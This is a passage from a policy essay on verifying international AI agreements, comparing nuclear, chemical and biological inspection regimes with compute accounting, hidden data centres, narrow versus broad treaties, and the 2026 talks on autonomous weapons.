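The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, such as reactor fuel. A state using fuel enriched to 4 per cent would have to divert 1,875 kilograms of uranium to get 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and then enrich it further to make a bomb.

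Bookkeeping has limits at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore combines the books with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

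Another weakness is that a country may leave a whole facility out of its declaration. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA then inspected the country, found that it had violated its obligations, and reported it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself.

Physical measurements can sometimes distinguish items that look alike. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods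 do not yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies inspections to a much larger industry. Governments declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations. For the chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, governments must normally declare plant sites that produce more than 30 tonnes a year, and sites that produce more than 200 tonnes are subject to routine inspections. Smaller producers are exempt from these checks, but the ban on chemical weapons still applies to them.

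A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection", which can begin on 12 hours' notice. The suspected state cannot refuse it, but it may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical weapons as having a narrow military role, while chemistry was used throughout the economy. Companies therefore pressed negotiators to protect their trade secrets in this way, but the final treaty still allowed inspections. Inspections have not guaranteed compliance, as Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons and did not cooperate fully with inspectors. The other parties eventually suspended some of its rights.

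The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and accounting for material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not work for it. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory could hand over every flask but one and grow a new stock within days. Checking equipment would help little, because vaccine makers also use fermenters.

The Soviet Union exploited this gap. It helped to draft the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. According to Wasil and colleagues, defectors eventually exposed the programme, and the convention had no means of detecting it.

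In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could reveal the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence programme. These are the two problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The negotiations collapsed, and the parties have not agreed on a replacement.

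### What inspectors could check in AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the main things that AI developers need and identifies advanced AI chips as the best thing for inspectors to count. These chips are fairly specialised, and large AI projects need thousands of them in buildings that are hard to miss. The other inputs are less suitable because training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have too many other uses.

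Such a system would have to answer four questions. Did the developer describe its work accurately? Did that work follow the rules? Did known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there any undeclared data centres? Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would break the rules in whichever way inspectors were least able to detect, so strong checks on three of these questions would not help much if the fourth were checked poorly.

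Only a few factories make advanced chips, and they are enormous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to find.

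**Known data centres.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says physical inspections are possible today but are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site permanently. They cite the precedent of American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets.

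**The amount of computing.** Inspectors could keep accounts of calculations much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at half their maximum speed, the total is:

10^4 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

If the owner declared only 0.8 × 10^25, inspectors would ask about the rest. But they would need to know how efficiently the chips were running. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could hide work by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors assumed. In this example, an actual rate of 60 per cent would leave about 2.6 × 10^24 operations unaccounted for, more than enough for a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban.

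To make a training run checkable, a developer could save copies of its model at regular points. Inspectors would then choose a stretch between two copies at random, repeat it with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matched the second copy. If one stretch in 100 was false, checking 300 would expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If only one in 10,000 was false, the probability would drop to 3 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones.

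*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, without putting devices on each chip. The first START treaty used a similar method. American and Russian inspectors stayed around the clock at certain sites and searched every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The record would be evidence of what the chips did, but it would not show whether the work was allowed and could not reveal a hidden data centre.

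Testers could ask an AI model for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack and score the answers. To protect the developer's secrets, the test could run in a sealed computing environment that reports only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues describe a small trial of such confidential tests by the UK's AI Security Institute with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. They caution that current versions of the technology are probably hackable and that tests of dangerous abilities are still limited.

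Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work all rely on people, and they are the closest to being ready of the methods Baker and colleagues examined. A large AI project involves hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff make regular visits of equal length to an office that inspectors control, so that an employer can't identify who reported one. It isn't clear how well this would work in a state that selects loyal staff and tells each of them very little. Still, an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme.

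### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before the other checks do. They estimate that inspectors could find most data centres with the power of 10,000 H100 chips if the owners were not trying to hide them. Below that size, data centres soon become hard to distinguish from other buildings.

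The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run of 10^25 or 10^24 operations if its chips ran at half their maximum speed.

| H100 chips | Electric power | View from outside | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size | 23 days | 2 days |
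| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 months | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 6 years | 8 months |

Proposed bans set limits ranging from 10^24 operations, in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed 10^24 in under a month, while exceeding 10^25 would require either a conspicuous site or much more time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose 10^25 but expect that experts would have to keep revising the figure as algorithms improve. Each reduction would make hidden violations easier.

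The evidence on detection is limited. One computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10,000-chip figure on that single analysis, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but about a million chips could still be unaccounted for. They conclude that inspectors could not be sure of finding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide it.

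### Copies, small projects and uses

A finished model is far easier to hide than the chips that trained it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server can run it. Inspectors who seized one copy could not show that it was the last, much as inspectors who seized a flask of bacteria could not rule out another.

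Verification would also largely miss small projects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users. They acknowledge that an advanced model may not need to run on that scale to be dangerous, and that small models may be enough for many military tasks.

Proving that a general model lacks a particular ability is harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, explains that militarily decisive abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress. A developer would then have to find and suppress them, not just avoid adding them. A model that could not take part in an attack might still help invent something that could, and blocking that help might also block useful science.

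Some rules restrict what goes into a model so that inspectors don't have to judge its abilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a treaty that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and prohibit the model from scoring above a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could sort the data into code and everything else, which is simpler than predicting what a model might do. But they would first have to confirm that the developer had shown them all the data.

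### Is a narrow or a broad rule easier to check?

A rule about one danger often needs more inspection than a rule about AI as a whole. Baker and colleagues show that some of the bluntest rules need the fewest checks. To enforce a cap on how many AI chips a country may own, inspectors only have to find the chips. They do not need to know what the chips are doing, so they need not see any models or customer data. A ban on helping terrorists make pathogens affects far less of what people do with AI, but to enforce it directly, someone would have to know what users ask and what the model answers.

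| Possible rule | Where inspectors check | What they need to see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state may own more than a set number of AI chips. | Chip factories and data centres | How many chips there are, and where | Hidden data centres |
| No one may train a model with more than 10^25 operations. | Data centres | How much computing goes into training | Hidden or smaller runs |
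| No one may release a model that can help design a pathogen. | The finished model | Test results for every capable model | Undeclared models and abilities that the tests do not reveal |
| No one may use AI to design a pathogen. | The user's activity | Private requests and answers | Anyone who runs a private copy |
| No drone may attack without a human decision. | The weapon and its records | Military software and combat data | A change of settings after the inspection |

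The first two rules cover many kinds of harm, and inspectors could check them at a few large sites. The other three are narrower, but inspectors would have to examine models, private conversations or weapons to check them. Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone is most likely to apply to AI under these three rules, because civilian and military systems look alike and inspecting them reveals a great deal.

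A narrow rule can still be easy to check if the danger depends on something physical outside the AI system. Someone who uses a model to design a virus may have to order DNA from a company, so a treaty on pathogens could require companies to screen orders whether or not AI was involved. A treaty on cyberattacks would have no similar purchase to screen, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection.

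## The case for one danger at a time

Many scholars prefer a separate agreement for each danger because they think governments are more likely to sign one, even though narrow rules can be harder to check than broad ones. In *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, Dalton (2026) questions whether treaties could or should regulate something as widespread as AI. Dalton recommends agreements on particular problems, with armed conflict as the main example.

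The case for such agreements has five premises:

1. Rival governments can want to prevent the same harm while disagreeing about most other questions to do with AI.
2. A text about one harm gives them fewer points to argue over.
3. Each danger has its own experts and institutions and, in some cases, its own workable checks.
4. Peaceful uses of AI stay free.
5. If talks on one danger fail, talks on the others can continue.

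These premises are a reason to start with separate treaties, but they don't show that separate treaties would be enough. Suppose governments open talks on five dangers, and each set of talks has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is 3 per cent. Whether partial success is enough depends on how bad the remaining dangers are. If one of them could kill millions of people, four good treaties on the others would not make up for the missing one.

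### A smaller bargain

The United States and China compete over AI, but neither would gain if a terrorist used it to make a new virus. An agreement on that danger would not require them to settle who should lead in AI or who may buy the best chips.

Dalton draws on rational institutional design, a theory that explains a treaty's features by the problem states want it to solve. In a coordination problem, governments mostly need to pick the same rule. Once they agree on which radio frequencies ships will use, for example, nobody gains much by using another. In a cooperation problem, such as an arms race, each side would gain by cheating if the other kept its word, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating. AI could produce both kinds of problem. A common format for labelling AI-made images needs little policing, while a limit on autonomous weapons might need a great deal. Dalton expects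 that dealing with such problems separately would narrow negotiations and let countries agree first on what is feasible.

A broad text can attract extra disputes, as a recent United Nations vote shows. The General Assembly adopted its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy by consensus in 2006 and renewed it by consensus until 2026, when it had to vote and the text passed 140 to 3. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, the United States called the text bloated and objected to its references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals. Saudi Arabia, speaking for 57 states, regretted that the text did not condemn far-right violence against Muslims. A treaty on hijacking would have given delegates less opportunity to raise most of these subjects.

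But a narrow treaty gives negotiators less to trade. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A treaty limited to AI-assisted pathogens might offer little to a government that mainly wants AI for its schools and hospitals.

The premise about peaceful uses is easier to defend. CNAS likens promising "no AI" in war to promising no industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. Governments could not have kept or even defined such a promise, because civilian railways and factories could also serve an army. They did try to limit particular products of industry, including submarines, exploding bullets and poison gas. Some of those limits failed, but CNAS attributes the failures to how the weapons worked in war, and points out that the limits did not depend on restricting civilian use.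 Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, likewise argues that geopolitics hinders comprehensive rules on AI weapons, but that governments can still make progress through targeted bans and other limited measures.

### Evidence from 714 documents

In *Moving beyond competition*, a University of Cambridge policy paper, Turobov, Coyle and Harding also recommend working on one field at a time. They collected 714 documents that four international organisations published between 2016 and March 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published 363 of them, NATO 145, the World Trade Organization 143 and the United Nations 63.

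The researchers used ChatGPT to help identify themes in the documents, reviewed the themes by hand, and then drew a network linking each organisation to the themes it had written about. They treated shared themes as openings for cooperation and picked out environmental policy, health care, education, agriculture and cybersecurity. They argue that countries could start there, through existing institutions and without giving up sensitive information, and that early successes would build trust for harder subjects.

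The study is better evidence for cooperation on the benefits of AI than for treaties on its dangers. Of the five fields, only cybersecurity is mainly about preventing harm. Turobov and colleagues also favour fields where security concerns are low, but an agreement on weapons has to deal with those concerns directly.

The choice of documents also matters, because the OECD and NATO produced 508 of the 714, or 71 per cent, and neither China nor Russia belongs to either. Two organisations may also write about the same theme even if their members are not ready to accept any limits. Cooperation on crop monitoring might make it easier to talk about military drones later, but these documents cannot show whether it would.

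### Terrorism, one act at a time

International law on terrorism offers a longer test, because states have tried both approaches. A 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General lists 19 global treaties, protocols and amendments on the subject. Grouped by what they deal with, they are:

| Act or item | First agreement | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on board aircraft | 1963 | 2014 |
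| Hijacking aircraft | 1970 | 2010 |
| Attacks on civil aviation | 1971 | 1988 (airports), 2010 |
| Attacks on diplomats and other protected people | 1973 | |
| Hostage-taking | 1979 | |
| Theft and misuse of nuclear material | 1979 | 2005 |
| Attacks on ships and offshore platforms | 1988 (two agreements) | 2005 (two protocols) |
| Plastic explosives that detectors cannot find | 1991 | |
| Bombing | 1997 | |
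| Financing terrorism | 1999 | |
| Nuclear terrorism | 2005 | |

Many of these treaties describe an act, require each party to make it a crime, and require a party that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite that person. The bombings convention, for example, covers people who unlawfully and intentionally set off explosives in public places in order to kill. A prosecutor has to prove what the suspect did and intended, but not that the suspect was a terrorist. Two governments can therefore agree that blowing up a railway station is a crime even if they disagree about whether the separatist group responsible is a terrorist organisation.

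The bombings convention also excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict, because the laws of war already cover it. This kept the treaty out of another dispute, over whether a state's own army can commit terrorism.

Financing was harder to define, because a payment is dangerous only if it funds something dangerous. The 1999 convention refers to the crimes in earlier treaties and adds killing civilians to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. The addition comes close to a general definition of terrorism, but states accepted it in a treaty only about money.

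Many states have joined these treaties. *1997 International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, a database entry from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, lists 170 parties as of October 2025. It also shows that a state may join without accepting arbitration of disputes, which makes membership less of a commitment. The convention on nuclear material had 165 parties in May 2025, and 138 of them had joined its 2005 amendment.

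Attempts at a general treaty on terrorism have gone much worse. In 1972 the General Assembly set up a committee of 35 states, which considered a draft convention but did not reach agreement. Its members could not even agree whether to deal with the causes of terrorism separately from measures against it.

India tried again on 11 November 1996 with a draft Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism. As Anant explains in *Key hurdles to the adoption of the UN Comprehensive Convention on Terrorism*, its main aim was to make states help prosecute or extradite people who had committed terrorist acts in other countries. The narrower treaties already did this for particular acts. The Hindu reports that India wanted to fill the gaps between them, but that governments disagreed about whether to exclude struggles for self-determination and whether to include abuses by state forces.

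Suppose an armed group attacks the army of a country that has occupied its land. Some governments would call this terrorism and others resistance. Governments negotiating a general treaty on terrorism have to agree on which it is. At an earlier United Nations meeting on the draft, Malaysia asked for a definition that would separate terrorism from legitimate struggles for national liberation.

Nearly thirty years after India's proposal, states still have not agreed on the text. According to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, delegates repeated the arguments about self-determination and foreign occupation in late 2025. Several called for an agreed definition, and some thought it premature to begin formal treaty negotiations. The Assembly recommended another working group for the committee's 2026 session, which is scheduled for 5 October to 20 November (United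 Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*).

Meanwhile, governments kept making agreements on single acts, and nine of the 19 date from after India's proposal. Klein writes in *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* that the General Assembly adopted the bombings convention without a vote. Talks on financing moved even faster. AALCO (2003), an organisation of Asian and African governments that advises on international law, records that the Assembly took up a French draft at one annual session and adopted the convention at the next, in December 1999. So governments could agree on particular acts of terrorism even though they had not agreed on terrorism in general.

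This is good evidence for separate talks, but weaker evidence against a broad agreement on AI. The general terrorism treaty is stuck on how to define "terrorism", a word that condemns whoever it applies to. A broad AI agreement could avoid a comparable argument by using a measurement, such as training compute, although CNAS warns that the definition of AI is open to interpretation.

The terrorism treaties also deal mostly with private criminals whom governments already want to catch. Asking a government to give up one of its own weapons is harder. The closest AI equivalent would therefore be a treaty against helping terrorists make pathogens, not a treaty on military drones. The number of governments that joined the terrorism treaties is a measure of their willingness to join, not of whether the treaties reduced attacks.

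### Gaps, delays and dangers without a name

India wanted a general treaty because separate ones leave gaps between them, and other countries still make the same complaint. The United Arab Emirates told the UN in October 2025 that gaps in the current treaties threaten security as extremists take up new technologies (Ciric, 2025, *UAE urges renewed push for UN convention to combat terrorism*). Mexico complained of "legal vagueness and fragmentation" in the 2026 debate.

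AI governance already has some of this problem. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes so many parallel efforts that they can seem confusing or conflicting. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay on AI in international law, calls the current patchwork inadequate and proposes a comprehensive framework with common rules on the core issues and room for national differences.

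In political science, a regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that few analysts had examined how well models from other fields would suit AI, or how rivalry between states would limit such a system. Supporters of separate treaties, who often point to chemical or nuclear agreements as models, face the same questions.

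Supporters can reply that states do not have to choose permanently between broad and narrow agreements. India wanted to keep and strengthen the narrower treaties alongside its general one. States can also fill a gap when they notice it, by writing another treaty or by acting through the Security Council, as they did with Resolution 1540. But filling gaps later works best when they cause limited harm before states close them.

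Filling gaps also takes time. The bombings convention took effect in May 2001, almost three and a half years after states adopted it. Twenty years after states agreed to amend the nuclear material convention, 27 of its 165 parties had not joined the amendment. At that pace, developers could replace today's AI models several times before a treaty written for those models took effect.

Negotiators could work on several dangers at once, although a small foreign ministry may not have enough specialists to follow every set of talks. CNAS also suggests that one successful agreement makes the next easier, and thinks the 1997 ban on landmines probably helped states agree to ban cluster munitions. The cluster munitions treaty came eleven years later. Even so, the experience with terrorism gives no reason to expect a broad treaty to be faster.

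Dangers that nobody has foreseen are a more serious problem. In 1899, governments at a peace conference in The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, a loophole Germany used in the First World War. CNAS concludes that drafters are unlikely to predict the details of a new technology, so an early ban should focus on what a weapon is intended to do.

A purpose test would help if the harm is known but the method is new, as it did with the Novichok agents. It would not help if the harm is new. It also would not cover loss of control, which nobody intends. Supporters of separate treaties could propose one on loss of control too, but it would probably have to restrict how developers train and test their most capable models. That treaty would have a narrow aim but would resemble a broad agreement in practice, which partly explains why some people argue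 that AI's dangers share one source and need one set of rules.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of narrow treaties often cite the 1995 ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before such lasers were in wide use. CNAS says it has worked remarkably well so far, even without inspections.

The ban on blinding lasers was easy to agree on, partly because armies gave up little. Temporary dazzling stayed legal and has a similar effect on the battlefield. The ban depends on whether the designer intends to blind people permanently, so states did not have to predict how lasers would develop. Permanent blinding also seemed a new and especially cruel kind of injury. CNAS admits that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, but finds that unfamiliar injuries often provoke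 this reaction.

Timing probably mattered as well. CNAS argues that states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it and have officers who will argue for keeping it. But states may also refuse to give up something whose value they do not yet know. Many armed forces already think AI could change war, which makes such a refusal more likely.

The ban is also complete. CNAS found that complete bans on a weapon usually lasted longer than rules allowing it in some circumstances, such as attempts to permit air raids except on cities. The landmine and cluster munition treaties look simple because each forbids parties to use the weapon "under any circumstances", but their drafters put the complicated exceptions into the definitions. So a treaty that completely bans a small class of AI weapons may last longer than one that regulates a large class with many exceptions.

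The ban on blinding lasers is still a doubtful guide to AI, because armies did not need the weapon. CNAS accepts that many successful agreements deal with weapons that are not particularly effective. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than lasers, but nuclear-armed states keep them because they are so powerful. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work CNAS reviews, also treat effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether arms control succeeds. Narrow treaties may therefore have succeeded mostly because governments were willing to do without the weapons they covered.

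Chemical weapons are the best counterexample. Even the threat of gas makes soldiers wear masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and make them shoot less accurately. Most states have nevertheless stopped using chemical weapons in war. CNAS attributes this to the suffering they cause and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind. In the Second World War, Germany killed many people with gas but never used it against a power that could retaliate with it. Syria's government later used gas against its own people, who had no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

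Fear of retaliation could help deter governments from using AI against each other, if the victim can tell who was responsible. It would do little to stop a terrorist group, and it does not protect against loss of control.

A broad agreement would not solve the problem of weapons that governments want to keep. A government that refuses to limit its cyber weapons in a narrow treaty has no obvious reason to accept the same limit in a broad one, unless it gets something else in return.

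The history of narrow treaties is therefore more encouraging for some AI dangers than for others. Most governments have nothing to gain from AI that helps terrorists make pathogens, and they could agree to prevent it while keeping nearly all of AI's peaceful uses. Autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the UN for years, are a harder case because armies expect them to be useful in battle. Cyber weapons may be harder still, since governments already use them and victims often cannot prove who attacked them.

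## Agreements and talks on single dangers from AI

Governments have mostly dealt with AI's dangers one at a time. The table shows their progress as of late November 2026.

| Subject | What governments agreed | Who agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | To "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Undecided |
| Military AI in general | Principles for responsible use | 35 states, without the United States or China | None |
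| Use of nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision | The United States and China, 2024 | None |
| Major military operations | A human should be involved | The United States and China, 2026, according to an American minister | None, and no written text |
| Germs and toxins designed with AI | The existing ban on biological weapons covers them | The 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention | Binding, but without inspectors |
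| AI incidents and cyberattacks | To notify each other of threats | The United States and China, 2026 | No treaty |

### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses their targets from a distance. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

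It can be hard to tell which weapons are autonomous. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. If the pilot has picked out a tank and the software only keeps the drone on course, a person has still chosen the target. But if the software can switch to another vehicle when it loses track of the first, it may attack a target that no person approved.

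The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need special rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the others. It argues that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, may not behave as its user expects.

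Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons have military reasons. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) mentions that the weapons could react faster than people and that armies could put fewer of their own soldiers in danger.

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already had protocols on mines and blinding lasers. They set up a group of government experts in 2016 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. At a review conference in 2021, many parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed this. China said it could accept binding rules if states first agreed on definitions.

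The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few countries supported it. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for that result.

In 2023 the parties gave the experts until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines. Governments that disagreed about whether it should be legally binding could therefore work on the same text, but they put off their main disagreement for three years.

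Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. At the experts' meeting in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later the number was 76, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its members. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate. The vote is a weaker sign of support, because a government can back a resolution without committing itself to a particular text or date.

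The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomes some of it. The experts' report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law.

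But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version does not mention the design and development of the weapons. If a treaty followed it, states might be free to build weapons that they could not lawfully use, as they were under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on gas and germ warfare. The experts also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers could test at least some of these properties before a battle, whereas investigators can judge whether an attack was lawful only after it has happened.

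### Two more years of talks

The next review conference, in November 2026, was supposed to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

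Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafts, including how the main sentence changed, though Løvold's judgements are partisan because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | What the parties would do |
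|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, and in later drafts an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
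| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up any commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that his government had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

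The 128 countries agreed to two more years of work by the expert group, which may recommend whether the instrument on autonomous weapons should be binding. Some news reports missed this. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), for example, says that the countries agreed to open formal negotiations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a binding treaty is still possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted the treaty finished by the end of 2026. Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol even if the experts recommend one.

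### The consensus rule

The convention's parties decide by consensus and cannot vote when consensus fails. Seventy of the 128 parties would have been enough for a simple majority, but a two-thirds majority would take 86.

The rule affects bargaining well before the final decision. Supporters of a text need the objector's agreement, so they offer concessions, and the objector can accept each one and ask for another. If talks fail, the objector keeps the existing situation, which it wanted anyway. The drafts of November 2026 followed this pattern.

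A government can also use the rule to delay procedural decisions. In November 2023, a three-day meeting of the parties lost more than a day because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The meeting then had to work informally, so observers and campaigners could not take part in the main discussions. In 2026, some formal sessions were cancelled because of similar objections.

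A government may block a protocol that it could simply decline to join, because a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. If 100 countries banned weapons that attack people without human approval, a non-member that used them would face more criticism, and its allies might refuse to host the weapons or supply parts for them.

The argument for consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers may achieve little. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules in 2026, and their weapons are among those a treaty would most need to cover. If the other parties had outvoted them, the three could have stayed out of the protocol and kept building the weapons.

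### Routes outside the convention

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves. States did this for antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. In 2021, Human Rights Watch proposed following that example. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for a process outside the current forum.

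Another possibility is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

Either route could produce a treaty quickly, but probably without the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In March 2026, ThePrint mentioned European countries that had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

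Still, a treaty may influence states that stay outside it. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after 1991, though it never joined the ban and sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Mines had also become less useful to a country with powerful aircraft and precision weapons, so the treaty does not fully explain this restraint.

Waiting is also risky. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones had already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a wide scale. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes, some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. States banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them, but by 2028 it may be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons.

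### The military AI summits

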